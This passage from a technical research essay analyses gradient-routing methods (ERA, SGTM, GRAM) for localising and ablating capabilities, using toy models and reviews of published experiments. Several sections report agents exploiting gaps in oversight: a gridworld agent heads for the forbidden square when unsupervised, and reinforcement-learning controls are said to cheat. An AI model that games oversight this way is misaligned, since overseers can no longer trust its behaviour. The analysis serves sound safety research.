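At $p=0.5$ this becomes $r=0.1\sqrt{f}$. Substituting into $r+f=1$ gives $\sqrt{f} = (-0.1+\sqrt{4.01})/2 \approx 0.951$, so $f\approx0.905$ and $r\approx0.095$.

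The sum of squared gradients in each part shows how an unlabelled update divides between the module and the rest of the network. The sum is $2e^2v^2 = 2e^2f$ for the module and $2e^2u^2=2e^2r$ for the rest, so the module's share is $f/(f+r)$. This share starts at one half and rises to about 0.9 at $p=0.5$. We use squares because a small step changes each part's output in proportion to its squared gradients. Measured by gradient size instead, the module's share rises only to about three quarters.

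| Fraction labelled | Additive: output after ablation | Additive: module's share at the end | Product: output after ablation | Product: module's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.98 |

After ablation, the additive model with 90% of the labels outputs 0.091 and the product model with 50% outputs 0.095. These outputs are nearly equal, although only the product model has features that reinforce themselves.

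### Teaching the module first

The difference between the models disappears if developers train the module to completion on labelled data before showing the network any unlabelled data. In the additive model, $f$ rises to 1 while $r$ stays at 0. In the product model, $f$ rises to 0.99 while $r$ stays at its starting value of 0.01. The unlabelled examples then produce no error and hence no update, so the rest of the network learns nothing in either model. This result comes from inoculation alone, even in the product model, where the module would receive 99% of the squared gradient if there were any.

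Suppose instead that the labelled examples teach only part of the behaviour, and training on them stops when the prediction reaches 0.8. During training on the unlabelled examples, the additive model splits the remaining 0.2 equally between its two parts, so the rest of the network learns 0.1. In the product model, both parts grow by a quarter, so the rest of the network goes from 0.01 to 0.0125. This increase is a fortieth of that in the additive model. Self-reinforcement therefore matters most for whatever the labelled examples failed to teach.

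Freezing the module after this first stage gives a worse result in both models, because the rest of the network then learns all of the missing 0.2. Ward and colleagues compare GRAFT with a frozen module of this kind, called an inoculation adapter. GRAFT does better, which they take as a hint that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. The additive model supports that conclusion but also shows that it is weak evidence about narrow absorption. In that model, just letting the module keep learning halves what the rest learns, even though each update is still divided equally between them.

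### Which toy model is closer to a real network?

Whether updates can divide unequally depends partly on how developers build the module. Ward and colleagues considered LoRA adapters, a popular design that adds a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix $W$. As a limiting case, they replace each product with a free matrix, so that the network uses $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. The two gradients are then identical on every unlabelled example:

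$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

This is the additive model in matrix form, and narrow absorption is impossible in it. Ward and colleagues suggest that a weaker version of this effect explains why LoRA adapters localised behaviour less well in their tests. They instead chose adapters with their own hidden neurons, which do not have this property.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A real LoRA adapter is a product of two matrices, like the product model, so its features should reinforce themselves to some extent. Separate hidden neurons may help for another reason, because they can respond to some inputs and not to others.

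Starting values also matter a great deal, because features that are already large when training begins have less room to outgrow the others. In the product model at $p=0.5$, the rest ends at 0.01 if every factor starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and at 0.39 if every factor starts at 0.5. Ward and colleagues start the output matrix of each adapter at zero and the other matrices at ordinary random values. A crude equivalent is to start one factor of each part at 0 and the other at 1. The rest then ends at 0.30, not much better than the additive model's 0.33, and the module's share of the squared gradient rises only to 0.60.

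The choice of optimiser can weaken the effect further. Both toy models use plain gradient descent. Ordinary Adam would cancel the masks if every batch had about the same mix of labelled and unlabelled examples, because masking would then only scale down the gradient for the rest of the network. The rest would then end at one half in both models for any $p$ below 1. With the correction that Ward and colleagues use, the masks work again and the additive model returns to 1/3 at $p=0.5$. The product model improves only to about 0.24, because the module's larger gradients no longer produce proportionately larger steps.

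*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) provides some evidence from real networks. Its method, GRAM, trains a shared core alongside a small module for each restricted topic. In its experiment on children's stories, every story on a restricted topic updated that topic's module and, with probability 0.3, the core as well. Under the additive model, the core would end up with 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of what there was to learn, compared with about 4% under the product model.

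Roland and colleagues measured what remained by comparing each network with an ordinary one trained on everything. For one removed topic, GRAM's loss matched the loss the ordinary network had reached 61% of the way through its training. For a network that had never trained on that topic, the matching point was slightly later, at 65%. The core therefore kept no visible benefit from its updates on the topic, as the product model would predict.

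However, GRAM was also slightly worse on general stories (94% against 96%), which may hide a small benefit. The core may have learned things about the topic that were useful only when the module was on. The result is evidence against an equal split, but it does not establish self-reinforcement.

### Deeper modules and larger steps

Real modules are deeper than either toy model, and depth strengthens the tendency for one part to take over. If each part is a product of $L$ factors, the gradient for one factor is proportional to the product of the other $L-1$. If one part's factors are twice as large as another's, they grow $2^{L-1}$ times as fast. The additive model is the case $L=1$, where size makes no difference. With three factors per part and the product model's starting output of 0.01, the rest ends at 0.044 instead of 0.095 when half the examples have labels.

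*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks of this kind without any routing. When the gradient steps are small, the path that starts slightly ahead ends up carrying nearly all of a feature. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses a similar network to model competition between two eyes. Its simulations temporarily switch off one path, as if covering an eye, and reproduce patterns of competition seen in animal experiments.

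Large training steps can undo the concentration of a feature in one path. Kim and Lee prove that putting a whole feature in one path creates a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply around the solution. If the steps are too large for that sharpness, training oscillates and gradually moves some of the feature into the other paths. Dividing the feature equally among $H$ paths of $L$ factors each multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$. For two paths of three factors each, this multiplier is about 0.79. For two paths of two factors each, it is exactly 1, so rebalancing does not reduce the sharpness in the product model.

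In a deeper network, then, large steps could move part of a capability from the target module into the rest of the network, where it would survive ablation. Kim and Lee also saw rebalancing in a small nonlinear network, but they did not use gradient masks. It is still unknown whether labelled examples, which keep updating only the module, would prevent this rebalancing.

### Capacity split

Ablation halves the output in the first row of the toy models' table, even though that row uses no labels or routing. Two parallel parts trained on the same data often each produce part of the output, so deleting either one weakens everything they learned together. A no-routing control measures this effect, and any benefit claimed for routing has to exceed it.

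Halving a signal can also remove a behaviour completely. Suppose a model cheats only when its output exceeds 0.6. With no labels, ablation would reduce the output from 1 to 0.5 and the cheating would stop. This may be why one of Ward and colleagues' controls rarely cheated after ablation. In their main reinforcement-learning experiment, however, the control still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

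A capability may be split unevenly across the network. If small differences at the start decide which part takes over, an unrouted module may hold nearly all of the capability in one run and almost none in the next. A single control run could therefore overstate or understate how much such a module typically holds. Ward and colleagues partly addressed this in their fine-tuning experiment by deleting each adapter in turn and averaging the results.

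### Offsetting

Training minimises the loss on the network's combined output, so the rest of the network can learn to correct the target module's mistakes, and that correction remains after the module is ablated. Suppose the module wrongly adds 0.5 to the prediction on some harmless text where the right answer is 0. If the module is active on every such text, the rest of the network can learn to output −0.5, which makes the loss zero.

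Training the network some of the time without the module removes this solution. The prediction must then be right both with and without it, which is possible only if each part outputs 0 on the harmless text. Roland and colleagues do this deliberately in GRAM. On general data, GRAM switches on a random module with probability 0.5 for the stories and 0.2 in a larger experiment on scientific text and code, and otherwise runs the core alone. They found that switching on a module too often harms performance.

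Negative mask weights, which Cloud and colleagues used in some of their language models, encourage offsetting directly. Suppose that in the additive model each labelled example pushes the rest downwards as strongly as it pushes the module upwards. The rest then grows $1-2p$ times as fast as the module and ends at:

$$r = \frac{1-2p}{2-2p}$$

With half the examples labelled, the rest of the network ends up outputting exactly 0. With nine tenths labelled, it outputs −4 and the module outputs 5. These still add up to the right answer, 1, but deleting the module would leave the −4, and this remaining suppression would cause most of the large rise in the loss. Real masks are less extreme. Those for the children's stories varied from token to token, depending on how often each token appeared in the forget and retain texts.

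Grant and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to distinguish offsetting from inoculation. They tested both inoculation prompts and preventative steering, which adds the "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompts brought the gradient along that direction close to zero. Steering reversed the gradient, so training on evil answers pushed the model away from evil. In the additive model, this reversal corresponds to a frozen module whose output is too high. The rest of the network learns nothing at $f=1$ and −0.5 at $f=1.5$.

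The two methods also differed on models that were already evil. After further training on evil answers, a model trained with steering was 61 points less evil than one trained without a defence, while a rotating set of three inoculation prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. In a milder version of the test, a single fixed prompt gave a reduction of 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering. Inoculation mostly prevents new learning, whereas offsetting can also suppress what the rest of the network has already learned. Blocking the reversed gradient weakened steering's protection but didn't eliminate it, so here too the gradient's direction is only part of the cause.

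## What did the first gradient routing experiments show?

Cloud and colleagues released *Gradient Routing* in October 2024 and revised it that November. They base the claim of absorption on four experiments: the virology experiment described above, one on the word "California", one on children's stories and one on an agent moving around a grid. Another experiment, on handwritten digits, had complete labels, so it is mainly relevant to localisation, which it tests more strictly than any of the others.

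### Splitting the code for handwritten digits

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Cloud and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a code of 32 numbers for each image. Masks let gradients from images of digits 0 to 4 flow back only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. The decoder rebuilt each image from all 32 numbers.

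The researchers then trained extra decoders, called certificates, each on one half of the code, without changing the code itself. If the full decoder can rebuild a 3 but a certificate trained on the bottom half cannot, the bottom half probably contains little usable information about 3s. Ablation is a weaker test because it only shows that the existing decoder fails without the top half. A certificate can learn to use information in the bottom half that the original decoder never used.

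The table gives the bottom-half certificate's average error per pixel over 20 runs. At an error of about 0.32, the certificate produces nearly the same image for every digit.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only digits 5–9, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
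| Only digits 5–9, no routing, sparsity penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Masks on 5–9 only, stronger sparsity penalty on the bottom half | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The first two rows are good evidence that routing localised the digits, since the same penalties without routing produced no split. Routing without penalties also produced no split, because the certificate failed on both groups. A code learned only from 5 to 9 worked just as well for 0 to 4, presumably because handwritten digits share so many strokes, so the researchers had to add a sparsity penalty, which pushes the numbers in the code towards zero, to keep the two groups apart. With that penalty, leaving 0 to 4 out of the training data produced most of the split without any routing.

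Only the last row has anything like unlabelled forget data. In that variant, digits 0 to 4 had no mask and could train both halves of the code, while masks still kept digits 5 to 9 from training the top half. Information about 0 to 4 nevertheless ended up mostly in the top half. This could be due to absorption or to the sparsity penalty on the bottom half, which the researchers had also made nearly seven times as strong. Such a penalty drives information out of the bottom half whether or not the top half already has suitable features.

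A photograph classifier with 100 classes showed a similar split, but its accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

### One word in one dimension

The California experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Each layer reads from and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Cloud and colleagues reserved one entry in that list. Wherever the next token was "California", masks blocked the gradient through all entries except the reserved one at the outputs of layers 6 to 18. The model trained normally on all other tokens.

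To score a possible next token, the model compares its final state with that token's vector. The researchers ranked all tokens by how closely their vectors lined up with the reserved entry. Three forms of "California" came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". The masks had not directed any of those other names to the entry.

The entry also influenced what the model wrote. When the researchers shifted it by a fixed amount after layer 10, most of the text the model generated was about California or other states. One sample included the sentence "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." Another of the five samples was about the nervous system and mentioned no state.

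This is evidence for the first step in the three-step account of absorption, in which a narrow set of data creates features that are useful more widely. It is weaker evidence for the last step, in which the network does not learn those features elsewhere. Ordinary language models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar sentences, as "Oregon" and "California" do. If training pulls "California" towards one entry, "Oregon" will probably move partway with it, even if the model also stores a lot about Oregon in the other entries.

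A ranking cannot measure how much the model stores in the reserved entry. Deleting the entry and measuring the loss on other state names would be more informative, especially when compared with a model trained without masks. The researchers report steering with the entry, which shows that it has an effect but not that the rest of the model lacks the same knowledge.

### Removing trees from children's stories

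The experiment on children's stories bears more directly on absorption because it compares routing with other methods when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple stories generated by a language model. The forget set was the 20% of stories that contained "tree", "forest" or "woodland", singular or plural.

Their procedure, Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), first adds 64 new neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers. During training, masks steer what the model learns from selected tokens in labelled forget stories towards the new neurons. The researchers then delete those neurons and fine-tune the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage, which usually takes no more than two steps.

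The experiments varied the proportion of forget stories that had labels and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. The labelled stories were chosen at random, so the unlabelled ones were of the same kind. This is the easiest case for absorption, since anything the new neurons learn about trees from the labelled stories should also help on the unlabelled ones.

The comparison included three other methods:

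- Data filtering trains a new model without the labelled forget stories.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) takes a finished model and trains it to replace its internal states on forget stories with a random vector, while keeping its states on retain stories as they were.
- DEMix with ablation gives forget and retain stories separate experts, then deletes the forget expert.

For each method, the researchers measured how much the forget loss rose. To see whether the removal lasted, they retrained the model on 64 forget stories and measured the rise again, using the lowest forget loss the model reached.

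With incomplete labels, ERA raised the forget loss more than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining undid most of its effect, and filtering was the most robust to retraining. ERA did about as well as RMU after retraining, once the researchers adjusted for the general damage ERA had done. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

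Gradient routing also raised the loss on retain stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. Shilov and colleagues later attributed part of this increase to masking activations instead of parameters.

ERA's advantage over filtering is the important result for absorption. Both methods trained on the same unlabelled stories about trees, but the ERA model ended up worse at predicting such stories than the filtered model. The no-routing control described earlier makes capacity split an unlikely explanation. Some of the difference may arise because ablation makes the model worse at everything, including stories about trees. The masks provide another possible explanation.

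### Negative learning rates

In this experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the original neurons negative mask weights, which reverse the update, on the most characteristic tokens. Their general description allows weights down to −1, but the settings they list put the lowest at −0.75. Each token $t$ in a labelled forget story has a number $w_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on how often the token appears in forget stories compared with retain stories. The weight on the gradient for the original neurons in the first five layers is then:

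$$\alpha_t = w_t - 0.75\,(1-w_t)$$

The weight is −0.75 for "tree", which never appears in retain stories ($w_t=0$), and about 0.27 for "bird" ($w_t=0.585$). It is about 0.86 for "down", so the original neurons still learned nearly as much as usual about that word from labelled forget stories.

In an unlabelled story, the weight for "tree" is 1. If a fraction $p$ of the forget stories have labels and every occurrence of "tree" produces a gradient of the same size, the average push on the original neurons is:

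$$(1-p) - 0.75\,p = 1 - 1.75\,p$$

This falls to zero at $p=4/7$, or about 57%, where the labelled stories cancel everything the unlabelled ones teach those neurons about "tree". Filtering can only leave out the labelled stories, while ERA uses them to undo learning from the unlabelled ones. ERA could therefore beat filtering in a training run of limited length even if the new neurons absorbed nothing.

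The additive toy model from the previous section gives an idea of how large this effect could be. With a mask weight of −0.75, the rest of the network grows $1-1.75p$ times as fast as the module and ends at $(1-1.75p)/(2-1.75p)$.

| Fraction labelled | Output after ablation, mask weight 0 | Output after ablation, mask weight −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

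Using a negative weight with half the labels leaves about as little behind as using a weight of zero with nine tenths of them (0.09). The real model differs from this one in many ways, in particular because the masks applied to only five layers and later layers could learn from forget stories as usual. But the arithmetic shows that the negative weights are too large to ignore.

The researchers checked for an "internal tug of war" by comparing ERA models on routed tokens with a model that had never seen the word "tree". The ERA models did better, which is evidence against an extreme outcome like the −0.45 in the table, where the rest of the network works against the right answer. But the comparison model is a weak baseline, so the check cannot rule out partial cancellation, such as the fall from 0.33 to 0.11.

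Samples from the models also suggest that the effect of ERA differed from simple ignorance of trees. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model that had never trained on forget stories treated the tree as a shiny character called Bob, who went shopping for thread. The ablated ERA model continued the same opening with broken sentences about squirrels on a branch. Even in a story that did not start with a tree, it left out the word "tree": "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy."

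The ERA model seems to have lost the word "tree" but kept many associations with trees. One would expect this from masks that reverse learning on "tree" but let much of the surrounding text train the original neurons. However, there are only two samples for each model and opening, and they come from versions trained on four times as many stories.

The no-routing control cannot separate absorption from this effect, because it had neither masks nor negative weights. A version of ERA with zeros in place of the negative weights would come closer to separating them. The virology experiment largely avoids the problem because its negative weight is practically zero.

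### Why DEMix failed

DEMix did worst with incomplete labels. Its unlearning score was negative at every such setting, which means deleting the forget expert made the model better at forget stories.

At 50% labels, the forget expert would train on about 40,000 stories about trees. The retain expert would train on the other 360,000 stories, of which 40,000 also concern trees. When the researchers switched the forget stories to the retain expert, that expert had already trained on as many tree stories as the forget expert and on far more stories overall.

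Cloud and colleagues think this supports their account of absorption, which requires the target module to take part in the forward pass on unlabelled data. ERA's new neurons run on every story, whereas DEMix's forget expert never runs on an unlabelled story.

The reasoning is sound, but the comparison changes more than one thing at once. DEMix had no negative weights to undo what the retain expert learned from unlabelled stories. Its score also measures the change from before to after ablation, so a poorly trained forget expert lowers the score regardless of how much the retain expert knows. A fairer test of the forward-pass requirement would use ERA with the new neurons switched off on unlabelled stories and everything else unchanged.

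### Two experts in a gridworld

The remaining experiment uses reinforcement learning rather than text. An agent starts at a random place on a 5 × 5 grid that also contains two special squares, Diamond and Ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, or after 32 steps. The developers want the agent to go to Diamond, but can't always check which square it reached. Each special square is under oversight with probability $p$, and the agent can see which squares are under oversight.

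The task is hard because the reward has to be the same for Diamond and Ghost when the agent ends on a square without oversight. An agent penalised for visiting Ghost under oversight can therefore learn to avoid Ghost only when there is oversight, and otherwise go to whichever square is nearer. Cloud and colleagues found that their naive baseline eventually did this.

For routing, they rewarded the agent equally for both squares and built a policy from two experts and a gate. For a state $s$, the gate outputs a number $\Gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much each expert contributes:

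$$h = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{Diamond}}(s) + \bigl(1-\Gamma(s)\bigr)\,E_{\text{Ghost}}(s)$$

A final layer turned $h$ into probabilities for the four possible moves. If the agent reached a square under oversight, the masks let only the matching expert learn from the episode, and an extra loss trained the gate to favour that expert. All other episodes could update both experts and the gate. After training, the researchers set the gate to 1, which removed the Ghost expert.

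The resulting agent performed reasonably well with as little as 1% oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the baselines with six times as much oversight. A filtering baseline that learned only from episodes with a known outcome failed to find the best behaviour below 40% oversight, however long it trained.

Training consisted of about 10 million runs of 32 steps each, so 1% oversight could still mean roughly 100,000 labelled outcomes.

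The researchers also tried an "oracle" baseline with access to every outcome, but trained it on only a random fraction of the data. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent. Its return was eventually about 0.2 higher, because the routed agent would walk onto Ghost if Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond, though it almost never headed for Ghost alone.

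This result is relevant to both localisation and absorption. At 10% oversight, roughly nine in ten arrivals at Ghost had no mask and could have trained the Diamond expert to go there, but they apparently had little effect on it.

The gate offers a fairly simple explanation. On an episode without a mask, the gradients at the outputs of the two experts are:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{\text{Diamond}}} = \Gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{\text{Ghost}}} = (1-\Gamma)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

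If the gate gives the Ghost expert a weight of 0.9, that expert mostly determines where the agent goes and also receives nine tenths of the gradient. This update is unequal, as in the narrow sense of absorption, but the imbalance comes from a gate that the researchers trained with labels to choose between the experts. The language models in the other experiments had no such gate, so their unlabelled updates might not divide this way.

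The gridworld gate may also help explain why DEMix failed. DEMix sent every unlabelled story to the retain expert, whatever its topic, whereas the gate can learn from labelled episodes to send similar unlabelled ones to the matching expert. A module may therefore not need to be fully active on all unlabelled data, as long as it is active on the unlabelled forget data.

When the researchers removed the routing and kept the gate, the experts did not specialise reliably. When they kept the routing and fixed the gate at 0.5, the experts specialised somewhat at first, but on average this faded during training. The second result counts against the suggestion that absorption reinforces itself. Both experts were active on every unlabelled episode, as absorption requires, and the labelled episodes gave them a head start. If their features had kept attracting the right updates, the early specialisation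 should have lasted. The network was very small and its training signal was unusual, so the result may not carry over to language models, but no other 2024 experiment follows specialisation over time without a gate to maintain it.

### The early-stopping replication

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment* (2026) reproduces the gridworld experiment and questions its baselines. The naive agent's true performance rises, then falls as the agent learns to exploit the gaps in oversight. The original comparison used performance at the end of training, after this decline.

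The replication therefore added early stopping, a standard precaution in which developers set aside some labelled data, periodically test the model on it and keep the best version. At 1% oversight, half of the supervised episodes were used for training and half for this check. The naive agent then did about as well as the routed one across most levels of oversight, but slightly worse at 1%, because its peak performance was lower. The comparison across levels is approximate because the replication's figures for routing come from a graph in the original paper.

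Early stopping probably works here because the agent learns to reach Diamond before it learns to treat unsupervised squares differently, and training stops in between, when the score on the held-out episodes levels off. Those episodes should not expose the exploitation themselves, because they were all under oversight, where an agent that exploits the gaps still behaves well. If this is right, early stopping depends on the order in which the agent learns the two things, which could easily be different in a harder task. According to the replication, early stopping also needs supervised episodes that represent the rest, and these are hard to choose in more complex settings.

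The replication weakens the case that routing was necessary for good performance in this gridworld. It is less relevant to localisation or absorption, because it did not test what the two experts had learned. An early-stopped agent has no separate Ghost expert to delete, and further training on the same reward would teach it the behaviour that early stopping had prevented.

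## Where do unlabelled examples leave their updates?

The 2024 experiments inferred absorption from how badly ablated networks performed. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues looked for it more directly by measuring which parameters an unlabelled example would change. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), uses masks that multiply a gradient by 0 or 1, never by a negative number, so labelled examples cannot reverse what unlabelled ones teach the rest of the network. Such a reversal was a rival explanation for the results on children's stories.

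### Three streams of training data

SGTM sorts the training data into three streams.

| Stream | Target module in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | On | Target module |
| Unlabelled data of both kinds | On | Whole network |
| Labelled retain data | Off | Rest of the network |

Only examples with a confident label go into the first and last streams. Examples with doubtful labels go into the middle stream, so absorption would have to happen there. The labelled retain stream can be small. Shilov and colleagues filled it with a quarter of the retain data in one study and a tenth in another.

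### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first study used a 64-million-parameter model and children's stories in English and Spanish. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had translated the Spanish half from the English originals. The model trained once on all 1.2 billion tokens. The Spanish stories were the forget data, and the target module made up about 3% of each block.

To simulate imperfect labels, the researchers moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled stream. They chose these stories at random, so the module could learn almost everything it needed for the unlabelled stories from the labelled ones. Spanish and English also share few words, which makes them much easier to separate than harmful and harmless virology.

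In this study, labelled Spanish updated both the module and the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. The researchers let all the data update the embeddings because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks. The embeddings remain after ablation, and they make up 40% of the model: 512 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or 25.7 million parameters.

Deleting a module can leave a model giving Spanish tokens absurdly low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model has kept much of its knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore calibrated the models before comparing their losses. They added one adjustable number to each token's score and trained only these numbers, to minimise:

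$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

Calibration corrects tokens that have become too unlikely everywhere, but it can't help a model that no longer distinguishes Spanish text from English. Suppose that such a model still ranks the possible Spanish words correctly and that the two languages share no tokens. If the Spanish tokens together receive the same probability $q$ in every text, calibration minimises $-\ln q - 100\ln(1-q)$, which gives $q=1/101$. The loss on each Spanish token is then at least $\ln 101$, or about 4.6 nats, however good the ranking. Real models will be less extreme, but a high loss after calibration does not prove that the knowledge has gone.

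The Spanish loss dropped quickly with data filtering once even a few Spanish stories were unlabelled, but with SGTM it declined slowly and changed little until more than 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at every tested level of missing labels. SGTM also did better on both languages than the 2024 version of gradient routing. A wider test, which included English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish, gave similar results. SGTM's advantage over filtering was largest when between 40% and 80% of the Spanish was labelled.

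SGTM did worse on English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. But its Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model at any given English loss, so slower learning in general cannot explain its higher Spanish loss.

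### How leakage is measured

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into amounts of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens. For each ablated SGTM model, they then read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is this number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM model's training:

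$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, 20% of the Spanish data, were unlabelled. The ablated model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was about 0.007. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on every Spanish token that the labels missed.

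Leakage is the published measure closest to the counterfactual in the broad sense of absorption. It compares what the rest of a modular network learned from the unlabelled Spanish with what a network without a module learns from the same amount. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

A network learns far more from the first tokens of a new language than from later ones, so a leakage of 0.007 can mean that the rest of the network learned much more than 0.7% of what there was to learn. Going from 1,000 tokens of Spanish to 965,000 takes nearly ten doublings, and going from there to 144 million takes about seven more. If every doubling lowered the loss by the same amount, more than half of the reduction between 1,000 and 144 million tokens would come by 965,000.

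Damage from the ablation can also make leakage look lower than it is. Shilov and colleagues used uncalibrated losses here to simplify the comparison between model sizes. Under the same assumption about doublings, damage that raised the Spanish loss by one doubling's worth would halve the measured leakage. Reducing a true leakage of 1 to 0.007 would take seven times that increase, which seems too large for general damage to explain, since the English loss rose so little. But the rest of the network was trained on English without the module and never on Spanish without it. If it had learned some Spanish in a form that depended on the module, ablation would hide that knowledge, and the measured leakage would be too low.

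### Why larger models leaked less

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and leakage fell as model size increased at every level of missing labels. The module always had one head and 64 neurons per block, so its share of the neurons fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest. If the measurement mainly reflected how capacity was divided between the module and the rest of the model, more Spanish should have remained outside the module as its share shrank. The trend therefore counts against that explanation.

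But the larger models also trained for longer, with the largest taking about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so their modules had far more labelled Spanish to learn from.

The embeddings' share of the parameters also fell, from 83% in the smallest model to 40% in the largest, based on the published dimensions. All Spanish text, labelled or not, could update the embeddings, so the share of the model that labelled Spanish could update outside the module shrank as the models grew. Some of the measured leakage may have come from the labelled stories. Repeating the measurement with masked embeddings would show how much of the trend remains.

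All four models are tiny by current standards, and the largest is eight times the size of the smallest. Roland and colleagues have since tested their related method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the leakage figures come from the four small models.

### Gradient norms

Shilov and colleagues suggest that leakage is low because localisation reinforces itself: a module that has learned some Spanish should receive stronger gradients from unlabelled Spanish and so learn more.

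To check this, they took a trained model and ran held-out Spanish and English stories through it one at a time, with the module on and no masks. For each story they computed the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters, separately for the module and the rest of the network:

$$\text{relative gradient norm} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

On Spanish stories, this number was mostly higher for the module than for the rest of the network, and on English stories the order was reversed. The module's gradients were much stronger on Spanish than on English. The rest of the network had similar gradients on both languages, slightly stronger on English. These measurements are the basis for Shilov and colleagues' claim that unlabelled forget examples mostly update the module.

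The model in this analysis had trained with complete labels, so no Spanish story had ever updated its whole network. The Spanish stories were "unlabelled" only because the researchers left the masks off during measurement. The result therefore shows how a new, unlabelled Spanish story would affect a network that has already localised Spanish.

Absorption matters most near the start of training, when the module knows little Spanish and an unlabelled story can teach the rest of the network a great deal. Measurements at several points during training, in a model with many unlabelled stories, would show whether the module's share grows as the hypothesis predicts. A single measurement at the end cannot show that localisation reinforced itself, because the masks alone would also produce a module that specialises in Spanish.

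### Corrections for size and for the optimiser

Dividing the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters corrects for the module being small. A group with more parameters has a larger total gradient and a larger total weight, and these effects cancel. The ratio therefore measures roughly how strongly a story affects a typical parameter in each group, not how the whole update divides between the groups.

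The difference is large when one group is 31 times the size of the other, as it is here if one ignores the embeddings. Suppose that weights have the same typical size in both groups and that the module's relative gradient norm is $k$ times that of the rest. The module's share of the total squared gradient is then:

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+31}$$

The module's share of the update is 11% for $k=2$, 23% for $k=3$ and reaches half only at $k\approx5.6$. A share of 23% would be consistent with absorption in the narrow sense, since it far exceeds the module's 3% share of the parameters, but most of the update would go to the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues report distributions of relative norms rather than shares of the update, so the statement that unlabelled Spanish mostly updates the module holds for a typical parameter but not necessarily for the total update.

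Comparing the two languages within one group of parameters avoids this problem, because the weights are the same in both cases. The best-supported part of the result is therefore that the module responds much more strongly to Spanish than to English, while the rest of the parameters do not.

The relative gradient norm does not correct for the optimiser. Shilov and colleagues describe it as the relative change that an example causes in the parameters, which is accurate for plain gradient descent. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the usual size of its gradients. This shrinks the updates to parameters that regularly receive large gradients from Spanish stories.

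This could remove the whole difference. Suppose that half the stories are Spanish, that the module's gradient is 4 on Spanish and 1 on English, and that the gradient for the rest is 1 on both. In training with complete labels, the masks reduce the Spanish gradient for the rest to 0. If gradients from different stories are unrelated in direction, Adam's divisors are proportional to these root mean squares:

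$$\text{module: } \sqrt{\tfrac{16+1}{2}} \approx 2.9 \qquad\qquad \text{rest: } \sqrt{\tfrac{0+1}{2}} \approx 0.71$$

An unmasked Spanish story would then move a typical parameter by about 4/2.9 ≈ 1.4 units in the module and 1/0.71 ≈ 1.4 units in the rest, so the fourfold difference in gradients would disappear in the updates. These numbers are invented, and real gradients from similar stories partly agree in direction, but the example shows why one would have to measure the optimiser's actual steps.

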